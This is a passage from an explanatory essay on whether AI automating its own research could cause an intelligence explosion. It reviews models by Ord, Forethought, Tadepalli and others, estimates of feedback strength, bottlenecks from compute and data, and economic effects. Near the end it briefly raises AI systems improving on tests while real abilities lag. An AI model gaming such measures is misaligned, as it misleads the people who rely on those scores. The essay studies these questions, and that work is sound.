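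With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, so an A of 100 would become 10,000 in just over six months and 100 million about six months later. The result depends on where the delay occurs, and the proof doesn't cover systems that also have instant feedback.

### Can the turns keep getting shorter?

In 2025, before Ord's paper appeared, modelers at Forethought argued that the need to train new systems would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, developers could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computation.

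Training times don't necessarily approach zero when each run is somewhat faster than the last, although Forethought says this condition is enough. Runs of 2, 1.5, 1.25 months and so on keep getting faster but never take less than a month. If the runs instead take 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, with the nth run taking 12/n months, their times do approach zero, but the total time grows without limit. By Ord's theorem, neither series allows singular growth.

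Developers could also improve AI systems without training new ones, either by giving an existing model a short period of extra training or by improving its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Ord agrees that some feedback loops are very fast. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. But the fast loops involve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffolding while the underlying model stayed the same would probably run out of useful changes.

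Ord's conclusion that generation times have a minimum seems hard to avoid, though nobody knows whether that minimum is closer to a day or a year. But the modellers don't appear to need a true infinity. Forethought expects physical limits to slow progress eventually, and according to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity in their own equations as the point where the model breaks down.

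### More researchers or better ones?

In the AI version of Jones's model, A stands for efficiency. When it doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the researchers are no more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion. He sees the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent if that would speed research up more.

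Forethought tries to include intelligence by converting it into efficiency. It counts an improvement in capability as one doubling of software if the improvement raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Including intelligence matters because people have mostly valued AI progress for the new things it made possible. Developers were much more excited by GPT-4, which could do more than GPT-3.5, than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did much the same things more cheaply.

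But some improvements in capability may not be equivalent to any number of extra copies. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that in Jones's model enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible.

Tadepalli therefore models efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research AI systems can do with each unit of computing power, on the tasks they are able to do. Capability is the share of research tasks they are able to do at all. With computing power and the number of human researchers both fixed, he finds that runaway growth has two conditions:

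λ · η > β (efficiency)

λ · μ > (1 − σ) · β (capability)

When A rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ per cent. The parameter σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as the earlier threshold, λ > β.

Both conditions must hold, and greatly exceeding one doesn't make up for failing the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress, as in the laboratory with thousands of AI coders and nobody to decide what to try next. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of work, but all of that work must share a fixed amount of computing power.

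The limit set by the remaining human tasks depends heavily on σ. Suppose that AI systems can do 90 per cent of research tasks and that computing power is unlimited. If σ is close to 0, research can become at most ten times as productive as it was with people alone, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

In Tadepalli's model, AI systems never take over research completely because some tasks always need people, but growth can still run away if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough.

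This improves on treating all AI labour as interchangeable, but it only partly fills the gap Ord identified. Capability in the model reaches its maximum once AI systems can do every research task. Beyond that point, the model can represent a system with better ideas than any human only as one that does more work. The model is also continuous, with no minimum generation time, so Ord's objection to its infinity still applies.

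### Infinity on one scale

Many claims about the speed of AI progress depend on the choice of scale, as with chess ratings. For example, A can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm grows only exponentially. Ord points out that claims about singular growth are more robust, because if A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, even though the logarithm grows far more slowly before then. Researchers looking for singular growth therefore don't have to decide whether A or its logarithm is the right measure.

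Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, though. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on one task in 10, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it would become infinite if the system stopped making mistakes, even though the success rate would have risen only from 90 to 100 per cent.

Physics has a well-known example of the same thing. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the edge as well as at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge came only from his coordinates.

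METR's time horizon is somewhat like the average number of tasks between mistakes. A system with an infinite horizon could do tasks of any length without mistakes, as long as they were the kind METR tests. It could still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. The horizon also doesn't measure speed, so a very long one wouldn't necessarily shorten the generation time.

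Efficiency has a similar weakness. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's methods succeed in areas where nobody can cleanly grade answers automatically. Even with infinite efficiency, AI systems might remain worse than people at some kinds of work.

### Growth that levels off

If generation times have a minimum and capability has a ceiling, growth might go through several phases. The sequence Ord considers quite plausible is this:

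1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and generation times fall, so the percentage growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential during this phase.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. If each turn still improves capability by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at the beginning.
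4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the third phase, growth would become linear if each turn added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. If each turn brought a larger percentage gain than the last, as in Li and colleagues' model with a delay, growth would remain super-exponential until it approached the ceiling.

The ceiling might also be well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible. The best possible neural network could be far worse than a different design that no one has thought of. AI systems might lack the data to learn certain skills, especially those people find hard to put into words. An explosion could therefore be fast but still end sooner than people expect.

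### Does it matter that nothing becomes infinite?

The continuity of human history could break without anything becoming infinite. Ord stresses that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the growth curve kept exactly the same shape. If progress ran ten times faster, each year would bring advances that would otherwise have taken a decade.

Even feedback that is too weak to sustain itself could have dramatic effects for a while. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is only 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but AI software would still become 32 times better in about ten months.

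Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time can also be too slow to matter. If A grows by 2 per cent a year at the start and p is 1.1, A becomes infinite after 500 years. So an infinity in a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a singularity in history.

However, removing the infinity makes the case for a singularity harder to prove. In the continuous model, a forecaster who shows that r is above 1 and will stay there can conclude that growth will eventually exceed any level, at a date that depends on today's pace. If generation times have a minimum, the forecaster also needs to know how long it is. If each generation doubles capability, a minimum of one month allows growth of up to 4,096-fold a year, while a minimum of six months allows only fourfold. Fourfold annual growth is slower than the software progress that Chan and colleagues start from, in which efficiency doubles every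 4.5 months.

### Recognising runaway growth

If an important measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the next and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Ord shows that this pattern never reaches infinity, though someone who knew only the standard growth equation might conclude that it would.

More generally, he argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out singular growth unless we already know what kind of equation the growth follows. Weak feedback might come before much stronger feedback, or the reverse. Evidence that r is above 1 is still useful, but it applies only to the range of capabilities where someone has measured r.

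Even under ideal conditions, runaway growth could be nearly over before an observer could confirm it. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows in advance both the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs to see nine doublings to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. In their model, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the whole explosion lasts 19 months on average, and less than two months would remain after the ninth doubling.

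Smaller improvements would give more warning. By the same formula, roughly a third of the expected time would be left if each one raised capability by 10 per cent. Real observers know much less than this imaginary one, although they can also use evidence that the model leaves out. Ord suggests that leading AI companies might have to report their generation times, particularly for the initial training of new models and the reinforcement learning that follows.

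## Is the feedback strong enough today, and what could weaken it?

Economists have to infer the strength of the feedback in AI research from how fast AI has improved, how much research that took, and how much AI now contributes to that research. Some estimates suggest the feedback could produce a singularity within six years, while others find it five or ten times too weak to sustain itself. Much of this disagreement arises because some estimates describe what would happen if AI did all the research, and others describe what is happening now.

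### Progress compared with effort

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated the returns to research, r, from a period when people did nearly all the work. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimated efficiency growth from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers to represent effort. Software efficiency probably grew faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. In that case, progress would accelerate if AI did all the research, and could produce far better systems within months on existing computers.

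80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that r could be below 1, but that there is a good chance it is higher.

How good that chance is depends on which measurement of software progress one believes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. The table shows the value of r that each implies if research effort triples every year, which is roughly how fast leading AI companies have been adding staff and chips.

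| What the estimate covers | Growth in software efficiency per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, in a 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole development process, in a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates at the top of the table imply that progress would fizzle out, and those at the bottom imply that it would accelerate quickly. They vary so much partly because nobody measures improvements in algorithms directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of AI's improvement came from extra computing power and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Since 2024 they have had little reliable information about how much computing power companies use to train their models, so the share attributed to algorithms is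 uncertain too.

### From a better model to more research

The value of r shows what would happen once AI did all the research. To judge the loop as it is now, Cunningham and his eight co-authors also needed to know how much each improvement in AI adds to research while people are still doing much of it. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Their condition for this self-sustaining acceleration is

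returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

They set the first number to 1, with efficiency and effort both tripling every year. For the third, they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for AI systems. The relationship between computing power and scores implies that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

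The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. At 15 per cent a point, a gain of 4.5 points would roughly double research effort. So doubling efficiency would double effort, which would double efficiency again.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the actual figure, for which they have almost no direct evidence. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any more productive, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the meantime, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9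 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making staff four times as productive does not quadruple research effort, because research also needs computing power.

But the 9 per cent is an average, and recent gains could be much larger. Suppose that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. They mention that the share of research computing power OpenAI uses to run its own coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that OpenAI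 finds these systems increasingly valuable.

The threshold is uncertain as well. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same research effort, the threshold would be only about 7 per cent a point, so 9 per cent would be enough to sustain the loop. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

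### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

The feedback would have to be a little less than twice as strong to sustain itself, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam says it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

One of his reasons is that OpenAI's agents complete only short stretches of research without help. He also argues that each gain in capability should speed research up by less than the one before, and that accelerating progress would take exponentially more computing power and money.

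Much of the gap could come from disagreement about how much AI is helping. The next table shows the results of Cunningham and colleagues' formula for different estimates of that help, again over 16 points. A feedback strength of 1 is just enough for the loop to sustain itself.

| Research productivity with AI, compared with no AI | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would need to be |
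|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.11 | 9 |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 5 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The formula gives Naam's range if AI has made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but those were also their own estimates.

A feedback loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress. With a strength of 0.56, a 10 per cent improvement leads to another of about 5.6 per cent, then one of 3.1 per cent, and so on. The improvements shrink towards zero, but including the first, they add up to more than twice the original 10 per cent.

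*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and die away when it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1. It depends on how the research process works, so no particular level of AI capability marks the point where runaway growth begins.

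### Adding money to the loop

Cunningham and colleagues left feedback through revenue out of their calculation because they expect it to be slower. In this loop, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, data and researchers to improve AI further.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback and also accounts for how research in one industry can make research in others more productive. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if all these kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. For example, if software feedback had a strength of 0.7 and economic feedback 0.4, each would be too weak alone, but their total of 1.1 would be enough.

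In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, having AI do all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

This doesn't contradict the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which shares an author with it. The simulation begins with fully automated software research, which no company has achieved, so the six years haven't started. The model's singularity is also a mathematical infinity, which Ord has shown to be impossible unless generation times shrink rapidly towards zero. The result is better read as showing that a little automation elsewhere could matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn it as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but that speed is one of the main points in dispute.

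Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. AI could improve software, chip design, or chip production. Forethought thinks that once AI had fully automated this work, progress would more likely than not accelerate through software alone, or through software and chip design together. It thinks progress would very likely accelerate eventually if chip production were included. An explosion could therefore still happen if the software feedback loop were too weak, but each cycle of the other loops takes longer.

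Economic feedback also depends on people being willing to pay. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still cover most of their spending. If the cost of each further advance grows faster than the economy, the money will eventually run out. Local opposition is also an obstacle. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

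### More code and more progress

AI companies can check whether their own work has sped up. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to the job for four years, so the fixes didn't save it four years of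 work.

A large improvement to one part of the code can also have little effect on the whole. If a company matched Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program in a part of its own training process that accounted for half the total cost, and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would become less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is rapid until the parts that AI can't improve account for nearly all the cost. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can't make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

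A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The following month, METR independently reached a different view, finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee). A few days earlier, Anthropic had warned in a filing for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI.

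Faster progress could simply come from bigger budgets. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of it. But METR relied on Anthropic's own index of capability and on data that the public can't see. Critics, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that the published evidence lacked rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities.

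METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, and it weakens Naam's September argument that there was no sign of acceleration. But it does not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because a loop with a strength well under 1 could also double the pace of progress.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also show that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, but progress can still accelerate if r is above 1.

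The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI's abilities. In 2023 AI systems couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 OpenAI had reported an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because persistence can uncover many easy improvements. The resemblance is closest where researchers can check an idea without much computing power, but testing a new way of training AI usually takes a lot of expensive chips.

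### Can more thinking replace computing power?

Suppose a company suddenly has a million AI researchers but no more computing power for experiments than it had before. The researchers could design each experiment more carefully, or they could spend most of their time waiting to run one.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2 and researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company minimizing its costs will use four times as much computing power per researcher. If σ is 0, that ratio won't change, just as a taxi needs one driver whatever drivers cost.

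The table shows what this means for AI research if computing power stays fixed, the number of researchers grows, and the formula gives the two inputs equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Research effort with a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

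When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot raise. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the usual condition for runaway growth, r above 1, applies if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, runaway growth on fixed hardware requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

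One estimate of σ is based on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on computing power and labour between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of their costs. This suggests that computing power can easily replace labour. The estimate was 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible.

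But AI models were also getting bigger. An idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test it at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of nearly full-size experiments it could run. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments, so they probably can't do without them. This time the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

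The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need computing power for. The analysis also has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. It assumes, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

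An error that stayed the same every year would do no harm, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The second estimate is more vulnerable because a constant ratio means the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes.

Forethought responds to the computing objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also improve the company's largest models by the same proportion, so an experiment at the new full size uses as large a share of the company's computing power as before. Forethought's reply therefore works only if researchers can learn enough from experiments that don't grow along with the models. AI systems might help by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small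 ones.

Even a good algorithm may be useless without enough computing power to exploit it. The first table in this section shows faster progress for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms add to capability only until they match the available computing power, and then nothing improves until the company gets more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found improvements that suit large models because they expected models to grow. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that don't need more of it.

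### Can money buy enough data?

Models can practise mathematics and programming without human examples. Many other research skills are harder to learn that way, so developers may run short of data to teach them.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, thinks the shortage will slow AI's improvement of itself as well as its use elsewhere. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports his argument that developing AI takes many skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down, such as running enormous computing clusters or sensing which experiment to try. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks such delays would stretch a takeoff over several more years.

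People who supply training material already see a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds simulated tasks in which AI systems learn by trial and reward. To teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. He warns that developers who try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

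Davidson replies that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers but tens of billions on computing power, so they could pay much more for data. He also expects automated researchers to find methods that need less data. Human learning shows that such methods are possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed far more practice.

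More money can attract experts from other jobs and fund the training of new ones, but it can't quickly buy experience that takes years to acquire or the results of studies that nobody has done. How much this matters depends on the task. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play against itself very quickly, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Improving code is more like chess, so a shortage of data is more likely to slow the choice of research directions than the improvement of code.

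Data may also explain some of the progress that economists attribute to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Removing low-quality text from a training set, for example, seems to bring a gain that developers can't repeat indefinitely. If past progress included many such gains, the future value of r could be lower than historical estimates. But AI systems could help design new training tasks, which would make the supply of data part of the feedback loop.

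According to Transformer, optimists and sceptics disagree mostly about timing. Optimists think AI could begin transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while sceptics expect this to take five years, twenty years or longer.

### The wait for the next model

Forethought expects training runs to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use more efficient algorithms to shorten them. So far, developers have mostly used those efficiency gains to train better models rather than to finish training sooner, and the computing power used in training has grown four- or fivefold a year even as algorithms improved. A company whose researchers were AI systems might be more willing to choose speed, since every month of waiting would hold up its whole workforce.

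Training time affects the pace of the loop more than its strength. Suppose each development cycle produces improvements 20 per cent larger than the last. The improvements then double in size in less than a year if a cycle takes three months, and in almost four years if it takes a year. If the improvements instead shrink with each cycle, shorter cycles only end the loop sooner.

### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

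All these estimates assume that AI will keep improving in roughly the way it has so far. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a sudden change. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that someone will eventually discover a different, more brain-like learning algorithm that can.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in our genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet the same brain invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that language models lack this core and make up for it with huge amounts of computing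 power and human effort.

If he is right, several bottlenecks would largely disappear. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. A system that learned as efficiently as people do would also need much less data. He thinks that once the new method began to look impressive, zero to 30 person-years of research might be enough to reach superintelligence. An explosion could then happen without recursive self-improvement, because people would already have found the crucial idea.

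One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. But he points out that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, took surprisingly long to arrive, and that a short mathematical proof can still be very hard to find.

This is a fair answer, and the brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Davidson relies on the same fact when he predicts that AI will soon need less data. But the brain doesn't show how much computing power an artificial version would need. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's power differed by a factor of 200, and Byrnes's figure of one graphics card rests on his own views about what the brain computes. It also took billions of people, not a single brain, thousands of years to invent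 farming and rockets, with each person learning from what others had already discovered.

The estimate of 30 person-years or less has even weaker support. Knowing how the cortex learns might let researchers build a system as capable as a person, but going well beyond that could require the same slow experiments that hold back AI research today. Training time might also remain a problem. People need about two decades to become researchers, so a machine that learned in the same way would have to learn much faster.

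Language models might discover the new method themselves, in which case Byrnes's explosion would be a late stage of the ordinary feedback loop. Byrnes doubts that they will contribute much more than other research tools have, and Reed also expects automated researchers to be relatively bad at inventing fundamentally new approaches. If both are right about this, current measurements of the loop are of little use for predicting when such a method will arrive. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

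## Would faster AI research transform the rest of the world?

Even a runaway improvement in AI would at first change only what happens inside data centres. All five routes to a singularity therefore need a further premise, that better AI would soon change enough of the outside world to break the continuity of human history. That takes several steps:

1. AI systems that become very good at AI research also become very good at other kinds of research.
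2. They make science as a whole much faster.
3. Faster science leads to technology that works outside the laboratory.
4. Factories, hospitals, armies and governments use this technology on a scale that changes how people live.

### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would probably bring about a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

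Because people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, living through such a decade would be like living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. That would clearly break the continuity of history, so the question is whether it could happen.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research it would take, using Jones's equation with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the economy as a whole. To make progress ten times faster straight away, research labour has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace while ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together that makes

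21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, AI research labour grows by a factor of about ten million in the decade after it reaches human parity. They calculate that this would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

But research also needs laboratories, and thinking harder does not by itself speed up a human drug trial. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

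That apparently huge margin of safety depends on how easily thinking can replace equipment. In their formula, research effort is proportional to C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is cognitive labour and P is physical labour and equipment. Ten thousand times as much thinking then produces about 630 times as much research with no new laboratories. But if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.3, a value some economists use for the tasks that make up the economy, then with the same spending shares even unlimited thinking would raise research effort by only about 70 per cent. So this elasticity matters far more than whether AI labour grows a million-fold or a billion-fold.

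MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect more thinking to speed up progress considerably. AI systems could choose experiments more carefully, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. And since overall progress is an average across fields, it could be fast even if particle physics made no progress, as long as mathematics and computational biology advanced quickly enough. But the average is a poor measure of how much daily life would change, because a century of progress in mathematics would change most people's lives much less than a century of progress in medicine.

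They also concede in a footnote that experiments might have to run one after another. In the version of the model they use for this, ten million times as much research labour makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas don't get any harder to find. They admit that "the case no longer seems clear" on that assumption.

### Machines that build machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new technology to lead to an industrial explosion. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If robots could do that work, factories could produce more robots, power stations and factories without running short of workers.

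One illustration of how fast the number of robots could grow assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year. The robot works almost round the clock, about five times as many hours as the worker, so its labour is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and repairs, it pays for itself in just over five months. If the owners spent all the income on more robots, their number could double about every six months.

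No robot on sale today could do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves compare the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. The calculation also holds the value of the work fixed, even though millions of robots competing for the same jobs would drive it down.

Their factory example is more cautious. Suppose that automated factories take two years to produce their own equivalent and devote three quarters of their capacity to doing so. The number of factories then doubles every two and a half years, growing by about 32 per cent a year. That would be slow compared with progress in AI software, but it would transform the physical world within a couple of decades.

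Natural resources would allow many such doublings. Humanity produces about 0.01 per cent as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, so solar panels covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans could support a hundredfold rise in energy use.

### Automating research and automating production

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models and reaches quite different conclusions about the effects of machines taking over research and the effects of machines taking over production.

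If machines can do all the work of production, then in the simplest model

output = A · K + B · L

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and B is how much each worker produces. A is how many new machines a machine can build in a year. Even if A never changes, output grows exponentially, because machines build machines that build machines. If A rises too, growth is super-exponential.

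Limited land and minerals would slow this but probably not prevent it. Natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of the world's income. In a model where that share is fixed at 5 per cent, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. Suppose technology improves by 1 per cent a year. If capital's share is a third, roughly what it is now, output grows by 1.5 per cent a year. With full automation, capital's share rises to 95 per cent and output grows by 20 per cent a year.

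The effect of automating research alone is much less certain. The returns to research, r, are probably close to or above 1 for AI software, but the usual estimate for the whole economy is only about a third. On that estimate, if people still had to do production, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology by only half, for example from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year with a population growing at 1 per cent a year. An explosion in AI software could therefore happen without an explosion in technology generally.

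Trammell and Korinek still expect an initial burst of progress. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, as many as there are human researchers. The stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. Progress might also lead to better robots, and research would then permanently speed up growth by helping to automate production.

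| What machines take over | Effect on economic growth |
|---|---|
| Production only | Much faster, and accelerating if the machines keep improving |
| Research only | Anything from a modest increase to an explosion |
| Both | Usually an explosion, until natural resources run short |

So the strongest economic argument for an abrupt change in history requires machines that can do physical work. A system that had only improved itself in a data centre might still be far from able to do such work.

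### Can AI learn everything in a data centre?

Tom Reed (2026) predicts in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems cut off from the world would keep getting better at tests while their other abilities lagged behind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programmers have left enormous amounts of their actual work on the internet, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He gives the example of the card game *Dominion*, which Claude can write about convincingly but doesn't play very well.

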